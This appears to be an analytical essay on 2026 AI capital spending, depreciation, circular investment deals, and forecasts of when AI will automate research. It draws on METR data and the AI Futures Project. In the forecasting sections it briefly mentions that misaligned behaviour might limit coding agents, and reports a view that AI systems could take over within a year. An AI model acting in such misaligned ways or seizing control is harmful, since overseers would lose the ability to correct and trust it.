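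Alphabet assumes that its servers and networking equipment last six years. About 60% of its planned 2026 capex was for servers, according to S&P Global (2026), which comes to roughly $120 billion. Writing that off over three years instead of six would raise the annual expense from $20 billion to $40 billion. The extra $20 billion is about an eighth of Alphabet's annualised third-quarter operating profit, and it comes from only one year's purchases. Buildings matter less because Alphabet writes off its data centres over seven to 40 years.

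The charges accumulate when a company buys more chips every year. The table is based on the assumption that the company spends $600 billion at the start of each year.

| Year | Yearly write-off, six-year life | Yearly write-off, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100bn | $200bn |
| 2 | $200bn | $400bn |
| 3 | $300bn | $600bn |
| 4 | $400bn | $600bn |
| 5 | $500bn | $600bn |
| 6 | $600bn | $600bn |

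In the long run, the yearly depreciation charge equals yearly spending, however long the equipment lasts. If the equipment has a shorter life, the charge reaches that level sooner, so revenue has to arrive sooner too.

Wiblin estimated in July that the AI industry would spend around $600 billion on capex in 2026, and that its data centres would need about $600 billion of revenue a year to give investors a good return. This revenue estimate looks too high for a single year's purchases, which would cost $100–200 billion a year to write off. If spending continues at that level, the estimate looks too low, because write-offs would use up the $600 billion and leave nothing for electricity, staff or profit. AI brought in far less than $600 billion a year at the time.

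The income a chip can earn matters more than the lifetime a company picks for it in its accounts. Wiblin says the price of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year over the past decade. If a chip's rent fell at that rate, it would earn 74% of its six-year income in the first three years, and writing off its cost evenly over six years would be too slow. But the rent on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. It was then slightly higher than two years before, even though much better chips were on sale. Some AI chips were still running at full capacity six to eight years after they were made.

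So far this evidence favours the companies' six-year estimate over the sceptics' three-year one, but it comes from a period of chip shortage. Rents could fall quickly if chip supply caught up or AI developers ran out of money, and chips bought at 2026 prices would then be the hardest to pay off.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also supplies the cluster on which Anthropic trains Claude, which has more than 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

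Sceptics worry that such deals send money round in a circle. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on renting the company's computers. The cloud company can report $10 billion of revenue, though no outside customer has paid for anything. The arrangement may still be sensible, since the developer gets to use the computers and may build a profitable product with them. But the revenue is poor evidence of demand, and it disappears if the investment stops.

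Stakes in other companies also make profits hard to interpret. Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, which Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), in *Amazon postQ*, attribute mainly to an investment. Microsoft's net income rose 32% in the third quarter, but 18% without the effect of its OpenAI stake, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). At Alphabet, losses on SpaceX and Anthropic reduced earnings per share from $2.67 to $2.12, as 정 (2026) reported in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*.

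The cloud businesses' own results are more informative because they leave out gains on shares. Operating profit at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud unit, rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year. Revenue grew 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. But these figures include AI developers' spending on computing, some of which is funded by investors. Payments from the developers' own customers are a better test of whether the spending can be sustained.

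### What AI developers earned

Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% over roughly the first half of 2026. Over the last three months of that period, the annualised rate was 1,600%, which means revenue about doubled in those months. Anthropic grew faster, and by May its revenue run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $47 billion. Wiblin thought the two companies were on track for a combined run rate above $200 billion by the end of the year.

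Anthropic was charging more for its models than it spent running them. Its gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving the models, rose from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May. Wiblin notes some dispute about which costs to count, and makes only the safer claim that Anthropic charges more than twice what it spends to produce an answer.

A 70% margin on $47 billion would leave $33 billion a year for research, training, salaries and everything else. A developer can spend more than that on its next model. It can't easily stop spending, because the cost of matching a given level of ability falls so fast that rivals can soon undercut an old model. The margin shows that customers value the product, but it may not cover the full cost of staying ahead. Investors in 2026 were betting that it would.

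These revenues are good evidence against the claim that AI was useless, since businesses don't usually spend tens of billions of dollars on something that doesn't help them. They are weaker evidence on whether the data centres would pay off. Even a run rate of $200 billion is only a third of Wiblin's $600 billion, and part of it goes on the developers' own staff and other costs. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't the only sources of income, though, since Meta and Alphabet also use AI to sell advertising. Meta's Muse models were not yet profitable, but the company expected to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

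### The trouble with extrapolating a run rate

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly eightfold in five and a half months. At that rate, it would grow 85-fold in a year. Wiblin points out that if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would exceed the current output of the whole world economy in early 2028.

Short periods make the problem worse, because annualising three months of growth means raising the growth factor to the fourth power. Anthropic's revenue grew about 3.3-fold over the most recent three months, or 116-fold at a yearly rate. If the last month's revenue had been 10% lower, the yearly figure would have been 76-fold. One large order or a price change could make that much difference. A run rate also assumes that customers will keep buying at the latest month's pace, but a company that pays for AI by the token can cut its use immediately.

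The level of revenue is much firmer evidence than its growth rate. Anthropic was earning several billion dollars a month by May, but the return on a data centre depends on how long the company could keep multiplying that revenue, which is a guess.

### The share falls of autumn 2026

Investors were nervous about capital spending all year, and the worry spread in late October. Amazon's shares had already fallen 10% in February when it announced its $200 billion spending plan alongside disappointing profits, GeekWire reported.

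Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, the day after it reported that its cloud revenue had doubled. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) links the fall to capex that exceeded operating cash flow and to doubts about returns from search advertising. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading that evening, although AWS had just had its fastest growth in almost five years. D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026) reports that investors were worried about how fast Amazon was burning cash. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported faster cloud growth and cash capex 14% lower than analysts expected (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布"炸裂"业绩*, 2026).

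All three companies had reported strong demand for their cloud services, and investors punished the two that were running short of cash.

Meta also had a free cash outflow for the quarter, of $2.12 billion according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), compared with $9.1 billion at Alphabet. Chang wrote that investors in early November were watching closely to see when the spending would begin to bring returns.

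These worries were about cash and returns, and a company can have problems with both while its models improve. The October price falls are consistent with the claim that investors had paid too much, but a few days of trading are weak evidence, since prices can overshoot in both directions, and the falls have little bearing on the other meaning of "bubble".

### What a squeeze would do to compute

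A fall in share prices can still slow AI progress later by making it harder for companies to raise money. They would then buy fewer chips while keeping the ones they had, so total compute would continue to grow, but more slowly.

Wiblin says the world's available compute was tripling every year. Suppose it starts a year at 1 unit and ends at 3, so companies add 2 units. The next year's growth depends on how much they spend and what chips cost. For simplicity, the table doesn't subtract chips that wear out.

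| Next year | Compute added | Total at year's end | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute triples again | 6 units | 9 units | 3-fold |
| Same spending, chips 30% cheaper | 2.9 units | 5.9 units | 2-fold |
| Same spending, same prices | 2 units | 5 units | 1.7-fold |
| Half the spending, same prices | 1 unit | 4 units | 1.3-fold |

Compute growth would therefore slow sharply even if spending only levelled off. That had not happened by October, when the largest companies were still promising to spend more in 2027. Long purchase commitments like Alphabet's also mean that a decision to spend less would take time to affect data centres.

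Supply was the more immediate limit in 2026. Amazon was installing AI chips at a rate of more than two million a year, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were "gobbling it up". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded what the company could supply. Alphabet was renting expensive capacity from other cloud companies to make up for its own shortage. Wiblin says the underlying limit was the number of machines that print advanced chips, which was growing by only about 20% a year. Compute can grow faster than that if each chip improves or if chipmakers give more of their output to AI, but extra spending can't quickly increase the number of machines. Some of it only raises prices, as Amazon found with memory.

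A chip shortage and a funding squeeze would both slow the growth of compute, but they would have opposite effects on companies that already own chips. A shortage keeps rental prices high and lets owners recover their costs over many years. A squeeze would leave fewer customers able to pay those prices, so old chips would lose value sooner and lenders would have more reason to lend less.

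## What forecasters concluded about timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Most timelines published in 2026 extended a measured trend, often METR's time horizon, so they depended on that trend continuing.

### The S-curve dispute

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania challenged that assumption in February. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data:

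*h* = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁*d* + δ₂))

Here *h* is a model's time horizon, *d* is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two constants set the curve's steepness and timing. This kind of curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its turning point and then levels off. The fitted curve reached its turning point on 6 June 2025, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

The forecasters didn't state the curve's ceiling, but a symmetric S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point, which here was in early June 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler et al., 2025) put the time horizon of o3, released that April, at around 110 minutes. METR's original figure for GPT-5, released in August, was 137 minutes. A straight line between the two gives about two hours in early June, which implies a ceiling of about four hours. Both models scored higher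 on METR's revised tasks, and the same calculation with those scores gives about five and a half hours.

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, were about 12 hours on the full set of tasks and seven hours on the private ones. Both estimates were imprecise but above that ceiling.

The curve had fitted the earlier data closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But these errors are in squared minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error is 14 minutes for GPT-5 but less than one second for GPT-3, whose horizon was nine seconds. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts about equally for every model. Ge and colleagues also acknowledged that they had scored the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

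Opus 4.6 is strong evidence against that particular ceiling. It can't rule out an S-curve with a later turning point, because an S-curve is almost exponential until it nears that point. Ge and colleagues made a similar argument about METR's forecast. They said they wanted to show how fragile the forecast was, and they accepted that exponential growth might continue.

Opus 4.6's results did not rule out their second model either. It multiplies the base model's ability by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The base model's curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. By then METR's tasks were too short for a clean test, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving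 rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still growing quickly in November.

In this account, growth looks exponential while several technologies are improving at once, and it slows as each one levels off. It continues only if new breakthroughs arrive in time. This reasonably describes how RL took over from pretraining in 2024, but it doesn't include a date for the last breakthrough.

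### Some doublings are harder than others

METR's formula treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without this assumption, letting the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

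GPT-4, with a time horizon of about four minutes, was near the start of the range where the horizon was easier to extend, so some of the progress that followed was probably less impressive than the chart suggests. But o3 and GPT-5 were already past 30 minutes, and the horizon kept doubling quickly from there. Correcting for the easier range therefore makes the recent acceleration look larger, if anything.

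Long extrapolations are also riskier if the difficulty of each doubling varies with task length. If the difficulty can change between three-minute and five-hour tasks, it can change again between day-long and year-long tasks, of which METR has few or none.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasts focus on the Automated Coder milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The dates below are medians, so each forecaster thought the milestone equally likely to come before or after their date.

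| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The December dates were a retreat. When the group published *AI 2027*, Lifland's median for a slightly more demanding milestone had been 2030.

The group's model tracks effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need and when a company will have that much. As AI takes over more of the research, algorithms improve faster, which brings that date closer.

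The original version based its requirement for an Automated Coder on METR's time horizon. Two inputs changed in early 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Because of METR's revised tasks and newer models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6, and reduced the task length that an Automated Coder must handle with 80% reliability from three years to one.

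In a simplified calculation, the faster doubling time shortens the forecast by 19 months and the lower requirement by only six. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes about 12.5 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Reaching a one-year horizon at the new pace takes 44 months. The full model is more complicated, but this example shows why a modest change in METR's trend could move the forecast by more than a year.

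By August the group was less happy with time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers. In its simplest form it assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

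*U* = 1 + (*U*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*D*)

*U*₀ is the present uplift, *t* is the time from now and *D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was already doubling programmers' speed, that *D* was five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The table shows results for different values of *U*₀ and *D*.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
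|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The last two rows use the range Kokotajlo took from METR's second trial of programmers, though METR considers that range too low. If uplift keeps doubling at the same pace, even a very small uplift today delays the milestone by only two years.

That pace is the weak point of the forecast because the survey figures behind it are hard to compare. Surveys at Anthropic put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 about seven months later, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Both also rely on programmers' judgement of their own speed. The forecasters partly allowed for these problems by choosing a longer doubling time than the surveys implied.

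Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave him similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had guessed the inputs to each, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged possible subconscious bias towards existing views. He also compared events with *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

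### The November forecasts

In November the group changed its forecasts far more sharply, mainly because of METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

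Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The new forecasts use more demanding milestones than the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expected one in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of one before 2029. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance of one before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

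| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (judgement about which research to pursue) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

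The last method produces the earliest date and deserves the least trust. It discards more than 96% of the simulations in Kokotajlo's August forecast and relies on the few that happened to match METR's estimate. If the model was badly wrong about November, its fastest simulations may be a poor guide to what comes next. An investigation into why it had failed reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but several rely on data from the same company.

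Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, reached a similar view. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, though the company said only that it "may imminently" do so. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

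### How much AI was speeding up research

METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. The central estimate fell to 1.4-fold when the team included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check how METR chose between these figures.

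In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up by less than its measures of coding and experiments suggested. According to Fortune (2026), people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

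OpenAI published a second report in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A company can't hand over its whole research process to agents while their success rate varies that much between types of task.

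The report also contained a sign of a bottleneck. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI about tenfold since July and were changing far more lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Researchers may have been choosing better experiments, or they may have lacked the compute to run more. In either case, their research sped up less than the increase in code suggests.

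In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) tested claims about how much AI speeds up work by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would make it worth losing 98% of the researchers, or 91% of the compute for experiments, to keep the latest models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of the staff or 30% of the compute, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3-fold by the same calculation.

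The OpenAI question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an already useful model, so the multiple of 1.3 understates the total benefit of AI. That multiple still suggests that the larger ones from Anthropic's polls are too high. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling the compute for experiments relative to its trend would speed up progress by 24% without help from AI.

Google DeepMind's progress also casts doubt on the idea that better internal models give a company a decisive lead. Tadepalli notes that its new Gemini models caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models in late 2026, although most observers believed its internal models were weaker than theirs.

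### The case for longer timelines

The case for longer timelines rests partly on doubts about the size of the speed-up, but Tadepalli's main objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. The AI Futures Project treats this step as more AI research, which the superhuman researcher would do quickly. People who expect longer timelines think the step will require data from the outside world, in fields where nobody can quickly check an answer. METR's assessment covers research on AI, so it provides almost no evidence on this disagreement. Existing benchmarks give some support to longer timelines, because AI does better on them at programming than at work that is harder to check.

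Some of the forecasters shared these concerns in August. Lifland moved his dates later than the model's because he expected a shortage of good training data and because an earlier model had proved too optimistic. Halstead thought that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour might limit how useful coding agents became, even if their technical skill kept improving. He put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he was far from confident in it and gave a one in ten chance that it would take until after October 2070.

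Growth in compute could also slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and research staff when they graded *AI 2027* in February. If AI research depends on experiments, faster programmers can only partly make up for a shortage of chips.

Another old argument for long timelines was that language models recombine what people have written and can't produce original insights. In mathematics, this became very hard to defend in late 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. But computers can check proofs, so doubt remains about whether AI can find good ideas where checking them takes months or depends on human judgement.

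### Who changed their minds

The news from Anthropic led many forecasters to change their timelines, though their new forecasts differed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thought some people were overreacting and that many should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

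Past forecasts give some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

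In September, OpenAI restated its goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months later. If it took up to three times as long, as in Todd's comparison, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. That comparison draws on a single period of unusually fast progress, and a goal this ambitious could easily take longer.
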